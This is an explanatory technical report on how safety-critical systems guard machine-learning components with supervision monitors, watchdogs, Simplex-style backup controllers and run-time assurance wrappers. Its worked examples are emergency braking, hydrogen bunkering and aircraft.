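# Monitoring and decision layers in safety-critical AI systems: supervision beside the AI, watchdogs and safety control

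## The components and why they are kept apart

Cars, trains, spacecraft and industrial plants now use machine learning for tasks that are hard to write down as rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image. A learned model makes mistakes that nobody can fully predict from its design. Where such a mistake could injure someone, engineers add other components that monitor the model and can override it. Some of these work on the AI side, such as a second model or a monitor that estimates whether a prediction is reliable. Others use no machine learning and come from functional safety, an engineering discipline decades older than today's neural networks. They include timers, range checks and a controller with final authority over the brakes or valves. Engineers disagree about which of these components can support the claim that the whole system is safe.

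### One frame through the system

In this example, a vehicle travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its camera sends 20 frames a second to a neural network, which requests braking when it detects an obstacle. The vehicle moves one metre in the 50 milliseconds between frames. If full braking slows the vehicle by 8 metres per second every second, it stops in 25 metres. The figures are invented but plausible for a dry road.

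A pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead. The camera adds a time stamp and a sequence number to the frame and sends it first to an input check, which is ordinary code that tests whether the image has the right size, an intact checksum and a recent time stamp. The check can only reject the frame if it fails these tests. It does not assess what the image shows, so a picture of a pedestrian in fog passes as easily as one of an empty road, provided the data arrived intact.

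The model then turns the frame into a prediction containing a pedestrian, a position, a confidence score, and a request to brake at 6 m/s², which would stop the vehicle in about 33 metres. A redundant model makes its own prediction from the same frame or one from another camera, and neither model can override the other.

The supervision component runs next to them. It receives the frame, the prediction and often some of the model's internal values, and outputs a verdict on whether to trust that prediction. *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, a CORDIS progress report on the European research project SAFEXPLAIN, lists reasons a prediction may not be trustworthy. The input may differ from the training data, as when a dog appears before a network trained only on people. The model may be unreliable even on input that resembles its training data. The image may also contain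 too little information, for instance because two objects overlap.

The diagnosis component detects faults and identifies the faulty part. It receives status signals from the camera, the processors and the data stream, and might detect that the image has not changed for ten frames although the wheels are turning. AIKO, the company that led the project's spacecraft case, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that the team injected sensor noise, delayed frames and deliberate disturbances of the model into a simulated docking approach, and that the diagnostics detected each one.

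Supervision and diagnosis send their results to the decision function and do not control the brakes directly. The decision function combines these results with the two predictions and outputs either a single brake command or a signal that it has no valid command. It can override either model. If one model detects a pedestrian and the other detects an empty road, the decision function applies the rule its designers chose in advance.

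The command then reaches safety control, the conventional layer between the components described so far and the brake actuator. Safety control also receives signals that do not depend on the network, such as wheel speed and perhaps a radar distance. It can cap the command, block it or replace it with a controlled stop, and no upstream component can override it. Alongside it runs a watchdog, an independent timer that triggers a reaction when a component fails to report correctly and on time.

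Late outputs and out-of-range outputs need different checks. A request to brake at 60 m/s² is physically impossible, and safety control can discard it based on its value alone. A request to brake at 6 m/s² has a normal value, but if it arrives 300 milliseconds late, the vehicle has already travelled six metres. Only the time stamp or the watchdog reveals the delay.

### A note on names

The division into AI-side and non-AI-side components is descriptive, and no standard uses it. The border is slightly unclear, and the decision function lies on it. The input check handles the model's inputs but goes on the non-AI side because it contains nothing learned. Diagnosis goes on the AI side even where it consists of ordinary code.

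Published designs make similar divisions under other names. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) has an "ML layer" and a "safety layer". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) puts the learned components in a "rich domain" and the safety-critical functions in a "safe domain", with a hypervisor (software that partitions one computer into separate compartments) between them. SAFEXPLAIN's demonstrator has replaceable blocks for inference, supervision and diagnosis, according to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025). The terms vary enough to cause problems, so *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, tries to reconcile the definitions of several research communities.

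"Supervisor" is the word most likely to mislead, because its meaning varies between sources. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), it means a run-time monitor for a neural network. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026), it means the human operators in a control room. The main international guidance on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 (reissued word for word by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024), also uses it for technical control functions that keep a system within fixed limits. These functions are much closer to safety control than to a supervision component.

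### What functional safety asks for

TR 5469 takes its basic definitions from IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. It includes an emergency brake, which protects people only if it works when they need it, but not a rounded edge on a machine, which protects them without doing anything.

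A safety function addresses a specific hazardous event, and the braking example has at least two. The vehicle may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard unnecessarily and a lorry behind may run into it. Making the system quicker to brake reduces the first risk but raises the second, so a claim that "the braking is safe" means little until someone says which event it covers.

An integrity level grades how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. IEC 61508 has four grades, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, has ASIL A to ASIL D. For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 means fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The standards also prescribe development methods, because engineers cannot calculate a failure rate for design mistakes as they can for worn-out components. The level applies to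 the whole function, for example from camera to brake, so a highly rated processor is not enough to give the function a high rating.

When something fails, the system should reach a safe state. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, follows ISO 26262 in defining this as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. The right mode depends on the hazard and on who is driving. If an assistance system brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, releasing the brakes and alerting an attentive driver may be enough. A driverless vehicle with a failed camera has nobody to alert and must stop, preferably clear of level crossings.

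The developer then has to convince an assessor of all this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is harder to write when the system uses learned models. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* points out that ISO 26262 relies on techniques such as source code review, and that a deep network may consist of hundreds of millions of parameters that no reviewer can interpret.

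### Three causes of danger

Random hardware faults, such as a flipped memory cell, a broken cable or an overheated processor, occur unpredictably and can affect one vehicle while an identical one keeps working. A design fault, such as a programmer confusing metres with feet in the distance calculation, puts the same error into every vehicle, and the error recurs whenever the same circumstances do. The standards call the result a systematic failure, and only a change to the design or to how people build or operate the system removes it. According to TR 5469, functional safety concentrated on random failures while engineers built safety functions purely in hardware, and its focus shifted to systematic failures as software replaced that hardware.

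The remaining cause is functional insufficiencies, which matter most for learned perception. The term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It covers gaps in the specification and limits of technical performance that lead to hazardous behaviour under particular conditions. The standard expressly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. ISO (2022) gives an example close to the one used here, in which an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Something in the scene, which the standard calls a triggering condition, has exposed a weakness in the perception, although nothing has broken.

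ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could be classed as design faults, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, whereas a detector that misses pedestrians in heavy rain may not depart from anything its developers specified. For AI in road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of the AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies.

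Suppose the pedestrian is carrying a large sheet of cardboard and the network misses them. The camera delivers a sharp image, and the processor carries out every multiplication correctly with the weights that training produced. After 40 milliseconds, the network outputs "no obstacle" and a brake request of zero. The image passes the input check, the request is within the permitted range, and the watchdog receives its signal on time. The network learned a function that gives the wrong answer for this image because its training data contained too little that resembled a person behind cardboard. An identical copy of the network on a second processor would return the same zero.

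The components differ in which of these causes they address.

| Component | Side | What it can overrule | Cause it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Non-AI | A damaged or outdated frame | Hardware and design faults in the camera and data link |
| Redundant model | AI | Nothing directly; it supplies a second prediction | Hardware faults, if it runs on separate hardware; insufficiencies, if it differs enough from the first model |
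| Supervision component | AI | Nothing directly; it marks a prediction as untrustworthy | Functional insufficiencies |
| Diagnosis component | AI | Nothing directly; it names a failed part | Hardware faults and some design faults |
| Decision function | On the seam | Either model's prediction | None of its own; it acts on the findings of the others |
| Safety control | Non-AI | Any command to the brakes | All three, but only where the command conflicts with a limit or an independent signal |
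| Watchdog | Non-AI | A component that is silent or late | Hardware and design faults that stop or delay a program |

The redundant model has two entries because its value depends on how it differs from the first model. An identical copy helps only with hardware faults. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which coordinates SAFEXPLAIN, offers a tool for running models redundantly and with diversity, so that a single fault is less likely to cause a failure. BSC's *Safexplain* counts both random hardware faults and mispredictions as such faults.

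Range checks have a similar limitation, familiar from conventional sensors. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) treats a learned model that estimates the charge left in a car battery as a sensor with a sensor's usual failure modes. The model's output may leave the valid range, carry a constant offset, stick at a plausible value or oscillate. A simple range check reliably catches only the first.

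### Why engineers separate them

The first reason to keep the components apart is that the monitor can then be simple. Skoglund and colleagues describe a well-known pattern in which a complex component does the work and a simpler monitor inhibits its output when that output leaves a safe range. The complex component performs better in normal operation, but engineers assign the safety requirements to the monitor because it is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level. When the monitor contains no AI, engineers also call it a safety cage or safety envelope.

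This works only if the monitor does not rely on the component it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* represents functions as nodes in a graph and dependences as edges, where a function that depends on another may inherit its faults. If safety control in the braking example took its obstacle distances from the network, it would also miss the pedestrian that the network missed. Safety-critical designs have therefore traditionally kept unverifiable ML outputs out of the safety layer.

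Keeping the components apart leaves the safety layer with poor information. Wheel speed and a radar return are trustworthy but reveal much less about the road than a camera image does. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes a controlled exception in which the safety layer uses selected AI outputs, such as lane detection, while the architecture keeps its formal guarantees.

### Usage levels and technology classes

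How much evidence an AI element needs depends on how closely it is involved in a safety function. TR 5469 grades this involvement in six usage levels, which the following variants of the braking vehicle illustrate.

| Usage level | Where the AI element stands | Variant of the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-relevant system, with automated decisions possible | The network's request triggers emergency braking |
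| A2 | Inside a safety-relevant system, without automated decisions | Conventional radar logic decides when to brake; a network reports dirt on the radar |
| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can decide automatically | A learning algorithm finds the braking thresholds, and engineers fix them in ordinary code |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A network sorts recorded drives so that testers can find rare scenes |
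| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | The network slows the vehicle early, so a separate conventional emergency brake has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with segregation that rules out any effect on it | The network labels objects on a passenger screen and has no path to the brakes |

The scale also applies to AI-side monitors that contain learned parts. A learned diagnostic normally belongs at A2, but TR 5469 adds that the rating can change with the diagnostic's role, since some diagnostics are critical to safety and others contribute very little. If a supervision component's verdict alone could cancel an emergency stop, it would be hard to say that the component makes no automated decisions.

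The scheme's other axis is the technology class, which describes how well existing methods can handle the technology. Class I technology fits existing functional-safety standards. A linear formula with a few parameters that an engineer can read and check is a good candidate. Class II technology fits the standards only in part, but additional design and testing methods can close the gap. For Class III, nobody has yet identified sufficient methods. A single network can span several classes, because the software libraries that execute it may belong to Class I while the learned model more likely belongs to Class II or III.

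The level and the class together determine what a developer can do. At levels A1 to C, a Class II element needs a suitable set of additional requirements. According to TR 5469, no such set was known for Class III elements in 2024. At these levels, the model must also stop learning before deployment. At level D, the concepts of the existing standards apply to every class, and the model may continue learning in operation.

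The distinction between levels C and D therefore matters a great deal, but it is not always easy to draw. Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship is refuelling. Human operators receive its forecasts, and an independent emergency shutdown acts when the gas reaches the lower flammability limit, regardless of the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues classify the AI as level D because it has no part in the shutdown. However, the forecasts are meant to help operators act early and avoid a shutdown, and the technical report's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. On that reading, the system belongs at level C, where its technology class would matter.

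The scheme is guidance, and the report offers it as an example of a classification. The report's successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in draft. The comment period on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which collects examples of application, closed in April 2026. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions placed around AI, so the series will not rule out either arrangement.

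So the people who design and assess each system must make this choice, and they fall into three camps. Some would keep the network outside the safety function and rest the whole safety claim on conventional layers. Others think that supervision, diagnosis and redundant models can support part of that claim. The third camp holds that the model itself needs assurance, because monitors will always miss some of its errors. Much depends on whether the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the component it guards, which Skoglund and colleagues make a condition for the safety cage. Where it cannot, that component keeps some of the safety requirements. Safety control can plausibly meet this condition for phantom braking by cutting the braking short. For the pedestrian behind the cardboard, it receives a braking request of zero, so it has nothing to block. Unless it can detect that pedestrian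 by its own means, part of the safety claim rests on the network and the components beside it.

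## The view that conventional layers alone should carry the safety claim

Engineers who want to keep the neural network out of the safety claim start from an old rule that somebody has to understand any part on which lives depend. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and that nobody can reach this understanding for learned components. They conclude that a system should trust its AI as little as possible and that simpler systems should guard the AI in several layers, some of which can be conventional parts that engineers assure to a high level. Nuclear plants similarly have a protection system, separate from the ordinary controls, that can shut the reactor down whatever those controls are doing.

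A developer might rely on a record of safe driving instead of explaining the network, but the record would have to be very long. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), it would take about 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that automated cars do better than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Such figures follow from assuming that failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in a time t is then e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. SIL 3 requires λ to be below one in ten million per hour, so the record would need 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle.

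A large fleet makes this more feasible, since 10,000 vehicles would need only 3,000 hours each. Jackson and colleagues raise another objection that is harder to answer. Any change to the code invalidates the record, because the evidence then describes a system that is no longer on the road. A developer who retrains the network every few months would have to restart the count each time and would never reach the required total.

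Mathematical proof can also provide confidence, but it takes a lot of work even for ordinary software. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code. According to Jackson and colleagues, its proof ran to 200,000 hand-written lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. A perception network doesn't even have a specification to prove the code against, since developers use machine learning precisely where nobody can write down the right output for every input. Engineers can instead shrink the part that needs proving, which they call the trusted base, so that everything outside it can fail without compromising safety.

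In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and they want engineers to pursue safe use. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial plants, supports this view in the Digi.no opinion piece *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", 2026). Agrell's example is an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and picks a course towards a collision. Independent monitoring, or fixed limits that the AI cannot cross, must then stop the error from becoming an accident. Agrell finds it hard to say whether an AI is safe in general, and more useful to ask what can go wrong when it performs a particular task.

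Bloomfield and Rushby hold a less strict version of this view, in which some guards may use AI. One of their examples, a geofence, does not need it. It compares a drone's position with a stored boundary and intervenes when the drone gets too close, which a few hundred lines of conventional code can do. A guard that keeps a car from hitting other road users has to detect them first. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is difficult without AI, so they allow the guard to contain learned software, provided that this software differs enough from the software being checked. Relying on conventional layers alone is most plausible where a guard can work like the geofence, and the designs that follow differ mainly in how closely they resemble it.

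### Advice without control

The simplest way to apply the argument is to give the AI no part in the safety function. Flehmig and colleagues do this in their design for hydrogen bunkering (ship refuelling), where the AI only advises the operators. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%, and the emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps when the concentration reaches 4%.

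Suppose a pipe connection starts to leak in a closed room on the ship. When any sensor reads more than 0.9% hydrogen, the AI opens a ten-second window. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the sensor readings, and the system averages their estimates. If they disagree strongly, the estimate is probably unreliable. A second model, a Gaussian process, then forecasts the concentration throughout the room, including places without a sensor, with an uncertainty range for each value.

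The operators in the control room see this forecast as a map. While the predicted concentration stays well below the limit, they continue as normal. If it approaches the limit, the system recommends a lower filling rate, ventilation or water sprinklers, and the operators decide whether to act. The AI cannot operate any of these. A rule-based input guard rejects missing values and signals that have stopped changing. Another monitor flags inputs unlike the training data.

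The shutdown has its own conventional logic unit, which reads the gas sensors and triggers the shutdown when one sensor, or an agreed group of them, reaches the 4% limit. The AI receives only a copy of the readings, so the shutdown still triggers if the AI wrongly forecasts that a leak is harmless. If the AI raises a false alarm, someone turns on the ventilation unnecessarily.

The test results show why the separation matters. The system's average error was about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen concentration when it estimated the leak rate itself, and 1.8 when Flehmig and colleagues supplied the true rate. These averages include readings far above the 4% limit, up to 31%, so the error near the limit may be smaller. Still, the forecast is not accurate enough to control when the valves close. The data also came from experiments and simulations of a channel 5.8 metres long, and Flehmig and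 colleagues accept that the trained model will not transfer directly to a ship. They think data-driven models cannot achieve the failure rates that safety functions require, and their design does not need the model to achieve them.

This approach requires the shutdown to meet its integrity level without help from the AI. Engineers have to assume in their calculations that every leak will reach the shutdown limit, because taking credit for leaks that operators stop early would make the safety claim depend on the AI's forecast. The copied sensor data must also flow only one way, to the AI, so that a fault in the AI cannot corrupt the original readings. A broken gas sensor would compromise both the forecast and the shutdown, but the shutdown already depended on that sensor before the AI was added.

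The arrangement is so clean because a cheap conventional sensor measures the hazard itself and closing a valve is nearly always safe. The drawback is that improving the forecast never reduces what the engineers must demand of the shutdown.

### Limits on an engine

In many applications the AI has to act to be useful, so a conventional layer must limit what it can do. Car makers faced this problem with ordinary software when they replaced the cable between accelerator pedal and throttle with electronics, because a programming error could then accelerate a car while the driver's foot was off the pedal. *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) dates the industry's first functional safety concepts to about fifteen years earlier and describes how manufacturers then harmonised their solutions. One result was E-Gas, a monitoring concept from a working group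 of the VDA, the German car industry association.

E-Gas has three levels. Level 1 is the function itself, which reads the pedal, calculates throttle opening, fuel and ignition, and performs the ordinary diagnosis of sensors and actuators. It is large, and engineers tune it for performance, fuel consumption and emissions.

Level 2 monitors the function. It uses a much simpler formula than Level 1 to calculate how much torque the driver could reasonably be asking for, based on the pedal position and a few other signals. It also estimates the torque the engine is producing. If the engine produces clearly more than the permitted amount for longer than a short tolerance time, Level 2 limits the engine's power or cuts the fuel.

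Level 3 monitors the controller. Levels 1 and 2 usually run on the same processor, so a damaged processor could get both calculations wrong. A separate monitoring chip therefore keeps sending the processor questions, and the processor must answer each correctly within a time window. A program stuck in a loop can keep sending an "alive" signal to a simpler watchdog, but it is unlikely to keep answering questions correctly. After too many wrong or late answers, the chip switches off power to the throttle actuator, and a spring moves the throttle to a nearly closed position. The engine-control patent *Monitoring the functional reliability of an internal combustion engine* claims a similar division, with a monitoring module separate from each function module and a higher-order group above them.

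Suppose that a neural network replaces part of Level 1 and chooses throttle and ignition settings to save fuel. Level 2 can stay as it is, because the permitted torque depends on the driver's pedal and not on how Level 1 chose its settings. For unintended acceleration, Level 2 can therefore treat the network like any other untrusted function and handle a strange decision by it the same way as a programming error.

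Texas Instruments (2022), in the documentation for one of its microcontroller families, describes E-Gas as a well-trusted architecture that can serve other applications if it suits them in timing, robustness, environment and feasibility of diagnosis. Diagnosis is the difficult condition for perception to meet. In E-Gas, the pedal gives Level 2 an independent indication of what the engine should be doing, but an automatic braking system has no equally simple signal to check its network against.

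### The Simplex architecture

E-Gas can limit the engine or cut its power, but it cannot drive the car. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced, adds a second controller that can take over the task. The main controller performs well but is hard to verify, and can be a neural network. The second controller is simple and conservative, and its developers verify it thoroughly. Jackson and colleagues give the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its main controller provides highly optimised flight over a wide range of conditions, while a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of that design.

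Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. The engineers choose variables that describe the state of the system. For the braking vehicle, its speed v and its distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead are enough. For simplicity, the obstacle in this example is stationary.

- The safe region S contains all the states without an accident. Here these are the states in which d is greater than zero.
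- The backup controller is the simple one. Here it brakes at 8 m/s² until the vehicle stands still.
- The recovery region R contains the states from which the backup can keep the system in S for good, under every disturbance that the engineers have allowed for. Here these are the states in which d is greater than v²/16, the braking distance.

At 20 m/s and 10 metres from the obstacle, the vehicle is still in the safe region because it hasn't hit anything. But it needs 25 metres to stop, so it has already left the recovery region and will crash. A monitor that switches at the edge of the safe region is therefore too late, and it has to switch at the edge of the recovery region instead.

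Even that is slightly too late, because the monitor checks only at intervals and the AI can do something unhelpful in between. Let T be the time between checks, and let Reach(x, T) be the set of all states that the system could pass through during T if it starts in state x and the AI issues the worst commands that the actuators can carry out. The AI may keep control only if

Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Every state the system can reach before the next check must be one from which the backup can still keep it safe. If even one of these states lies outside R, the backup takes over at once.

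The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the system starts in R. If the check passes, the system is still in R at the next check, by the definition of the condition. If the check fails, the backup takes over while the system is still in R and keeps it in S from then on. The states it passes through under the backup also belong to R, because the backup can keep the system in S from each of them by continuing as before. The system therefore never leaves R, which lies inside S. The proof does not depend on how the AI chooses its commands, which makes it attractive to anyone who cannot explain a neural network.

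If the check runs every 50 milliseconds and the vehicle can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², then in the worst case the AI accelerates at that rate until the next check. The vehicle then covers one metre, reaches 20.15 m/s and needs 25.4 metres to stop. The AI may therefore keep control only while the obstacle is more than about 26.4 metres away. If the AI holds its speed instead, the check passes at 27 metres and fails at 26, and full braking stops the vehicle one metre short of the obstacle. These figures leave out the time that brakes take to build up pressure, which would require the switch to braking to happen further from the obstacle.

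A less cautious monitor can test the command the AI proposes instead of the worst possible command. The AI then keeps control longer, but the monitor has to predict the effect of each command correctly.

Control can return to the AI when the system is well inside the recovery region, for example when the obstacle has gone or is more than 35 metres away. If the limit for returning were the same as the limit for switching, control could pass back and forth between the two controllers several times a second. A larger distance for returning prevents this, but it does not help if the AI has a lasting defect, because the AI will drive straight back to the boundary. Some designers therefore do not let the AI regain control until a person has looked at the problem.

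The proof also assumes that the values of v and d are correct. If the network supplies d and misses the pedestrian behind the cardboard, the check passes even when the pedestrian is one metre away. Jackson and colleagues point out that standard Simplex designs leave the conversion of raw sensor data into controller inputs outside the safety controller. The software that does this conversion is therefore part of the trusted base, and in an automated car it is usually a neural network.

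### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation has turned the idea into a standard. ASTM International, a US-based standards organisation, published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. The standard describes run-time assurance, a way to bound the behaviour of a complex function that developers cannot certify by the usual methods.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain run-time assurance as a combination of two older patterns. The first, like the safety cage, blocks bad commands but leaves the aircraft without the function. In the second, a backup takes over when the main function reports that it has failed, which helps only if the main function can recognise its own failure. In run-time assurance, a monitor controls the switch to the backup. The monitor receives trusted inputs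 and watches for invalid inputs, deviant outputs or signs that the program is not running properly. The monitor, switch and backup form a wrapper around the complex function, and developers must assure the wrapper to a higher level than the function inside.

The safety of a wrapper depends partly on where engineers draw its edge. Camera images are usually processed before they enter a network, for example by scaling them or removing empty values. If the monitor receives the same processed data, an error in the processing can cause errors in both the network and the monitor. Fenn and colleagues conclude that developers must either assure the shared processing to the same level as the monitor or give the monitor its own inputs.

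Cofer and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). A neural network uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centreline, and the aircraft steers by this estimate as it taxis. The design follows F3269. Several monitors of different kinds check that the aircraft is safe, and the team used tools to generate some critical components from formal specifications, so that they satisfy those specifications by construction. In a demonstration, the wrapper kept the aircraft safe when the network had defects, but the paper gives no failure rate. Taxiing is also a favourable case because the aircraft moves slowly and can usually stop, and instruments other than the camera can measure its position on a mapped runway.

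The pattern has its best record in a system that guards a human pilot. Since 2014 the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, or concentrate so much on a target that they fly into the ground. The system uses the aircraft's position and motion to continuously calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled its wings level and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. It does nothing until the path no longer clears the ground by a set margin, then flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

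This is the Simplex condition almost word for word. The system tests only whether the backup would still work, not whether the pilot is flying well. Its designers put avoiding harm and not interfering with the mission ahead of preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that took control unnecessarily. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who passed out in a turn at more than 8 g over Arizona in 2016.

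Fenn and colleagues regard the evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation as compelling. It is less clear how far this evidence applies to AI. A pilot is as opaque as any neural network, so opacity alone does not stop a guard from working. But the aviation system avoids mountains whose positions are already mapped, so it never has to recognise anything. The same guard around a network that looks for other aircraft would need some trusted way of finding them.

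Another obstacle is that current civil aviation practice lets the conventional layers carry most of the safety claim but not all of it. Civil aviation grades assurance from level A, the most demanding, to level E. According to Fenn and colleagues, even if the wrapper meets level A, the function inside must still meet level C, and nobody has an agreed method for showing that a neural network does.

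### Vehicles and robots

Designs for road vehicles cannot rely on a map of everything the vehicle might hit. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor for a parcel-delivery vehicle. The monitor uses the vehicle's speed and steering angle to calculate a zone that covers the braking path and a larger zone around it. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detects whether anything is in either zone. Another check measures the sharpness of camera images and rejects those that are too blurred. If a check fails, the monitor triggers an emergency stop, which only a human safety driver, in the vehicle or in a remote control centre, can release.

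The lidar check detects obstacles without having to classify them. A sheet of cardboard reflects a laser pulse whether or not the network recognises the person behind it, so the lidar check could catch the error that every other check in the braking example missed. The team tested the design with a model car in the laboratory and a full-size vehicle on a test track. But the safety requirement behind the lidar check covers only static obstacles. Monitoring the braking path also does little to protect a pedestrian who steps into it from the side when the vehicle is already too close to stop.

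Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) plan for faster traffic in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*. Their "safety supervisor" is a simpler second driving channel, which this report classes as safety control with a backup, not as a supervision component. One part detects critical errors in the main channel, and another drives the vehicle to a safe place. They found that duplicating the main channel would not solve the problem, because two complex channels are no easier to assure than one, and something else has to decide which is right when they disagree. They want the supervisor to use algorithms based on physical models, because engineers can predict and inspect these.

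The supervisor that Törngren and colleagues propose needs several manoeuvres, since stopping can itself be dangerous in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. They also point out that Simplex assumes engineers can list, at design time, every disturbance the recovery region must cover. This assumption causes no trouble in a laboratory, but on a public road other people keep creating new disturbances. Törngren and colleagues relax the assumption and look for other ways to decide when the supervisor should take over, but they present a functional architecture, not a tested vehicle.

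In factories, engineers control more of the surroundings. Hitachi commissioned the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS to develop a safety architecture for robot arms that learn their own movements. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a simulated arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a worker enters the area in different ways. The arm learned to plan its path by trial and error, which guarantees nothing about any particular movement. The engineers listed the risks and chose a countermeasure for each. Together, these self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the learned planner.

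Fraunhofer IKS ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the arm avoided harm and how often it finished its task. Each measure improved safety, and all of them together improved it more than any one alone, which suggests that they address different risks. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers this loss of productivity acceptable.

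The published account gives no rates for either result, so neither the gain nor the loss can be compared with an integrity level. It also leaves unclear whether the envelope contains learned parts. If one of the monitors is a neural network, the design partly fits the opposing view that AI-side components can count toward the safety claim. The project does support the weaker claim that, at least in simulation, external limits can make an unreliable planner safer with a tolerable loss.

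### What has to hold

Conventional layers need reliable inputs to carry the whole safety claim. The hydrogen shutdown measures gas, E-Gas reads a pedal, and the F-16 compares its position with a map. In each case, a conventional sensor or a stored record supplies the quantity that defines the danger. Choosing such an input is harder for objects on a road. Lidar and radar measure distance without a neural network, but it is difficult to tell a snowflake from something that matters with them alone. Rules for safe following distances still need positions as inputs. Jackson and colleagues propose certified control, in which the AI must give the monitor checkable sensor evidence that its action is safe.

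The monitor must also detect every dangerous failure. According to Fenn and colleagues, a wrapper can have the highest level of assurance only if it correctly detects all failure conditions of the AI function in all operating conditions, which they doubt is feasible for neural networks. A monitor can avoid part of this difficulty by measuring only the hazard, as the gas sensors do, and ignoring the AI's errors, because it then doesn't matter which error caused the danger. This works only if the hazard becomes measurable while there is still time to act, and someone has to show that it does.

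For conventional layers alone to carry the safety claim, they must be independent of the AI. A fault in the AI must not be able to stop the monitor, for instance by taking all the computing time on a shared processor. Nor may a common cause such as a power failure disable both, so separate hardware alone is not enough. Törngren and colleagues make avoiding such common causes a design principle. They also require a plan for the failure of the supervisor itself, because a vehicle whose backup has silently failed is relying on the AI alone. In their design, the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal-risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place.

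Finally, the system needs an adequate backup. A bunkering station can close its valves and wait, but a car in a tunnel needs a better option than stopping. The more a backup has to do, the less it resembles the simple component that made the argument attractive. Fenn and colleagues advise designers to weigh how frequently the AI function may fail against how well the backup performs. If the monitor rejects the AI every few minutes, the passengers depend largely on the backup, and the developer has to ask whether it is good enough to drive the whole journey.

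## The view that supervision beside the AI can carry part of the safety claim

A guard that uses no machine learning needs a trusted signal that reveals the danger, and some perception tasks offer none. The safe.trAIn project (2025) on driverless regional trains assumes that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles on the track. If so, a safety function that excludes machine learning cannot detect people on the track.

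A regional train running at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 metres to stop. At that range, a plain distance sensor would have to distinguish a person between the rails from a signal post, a bush or a passenger near the platform edge. If the sensor triggers the brakes for everything close to the track, the train will stop at stations it should pass. A map of fixed objects would help the system ignore signal posts, but it would not show where passengers are standing.

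Perception lacks a complete specification, which also makes it hard to write a better check by hand. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, point out that the safety standards for road vehicles assume complete specifications. A developer can specify that the system must detect pedestrians, but nobody knows how to translate this into requirements on pixels that cover every posture and every kind of light. A conventional monitor for the network's output would need the same translation.

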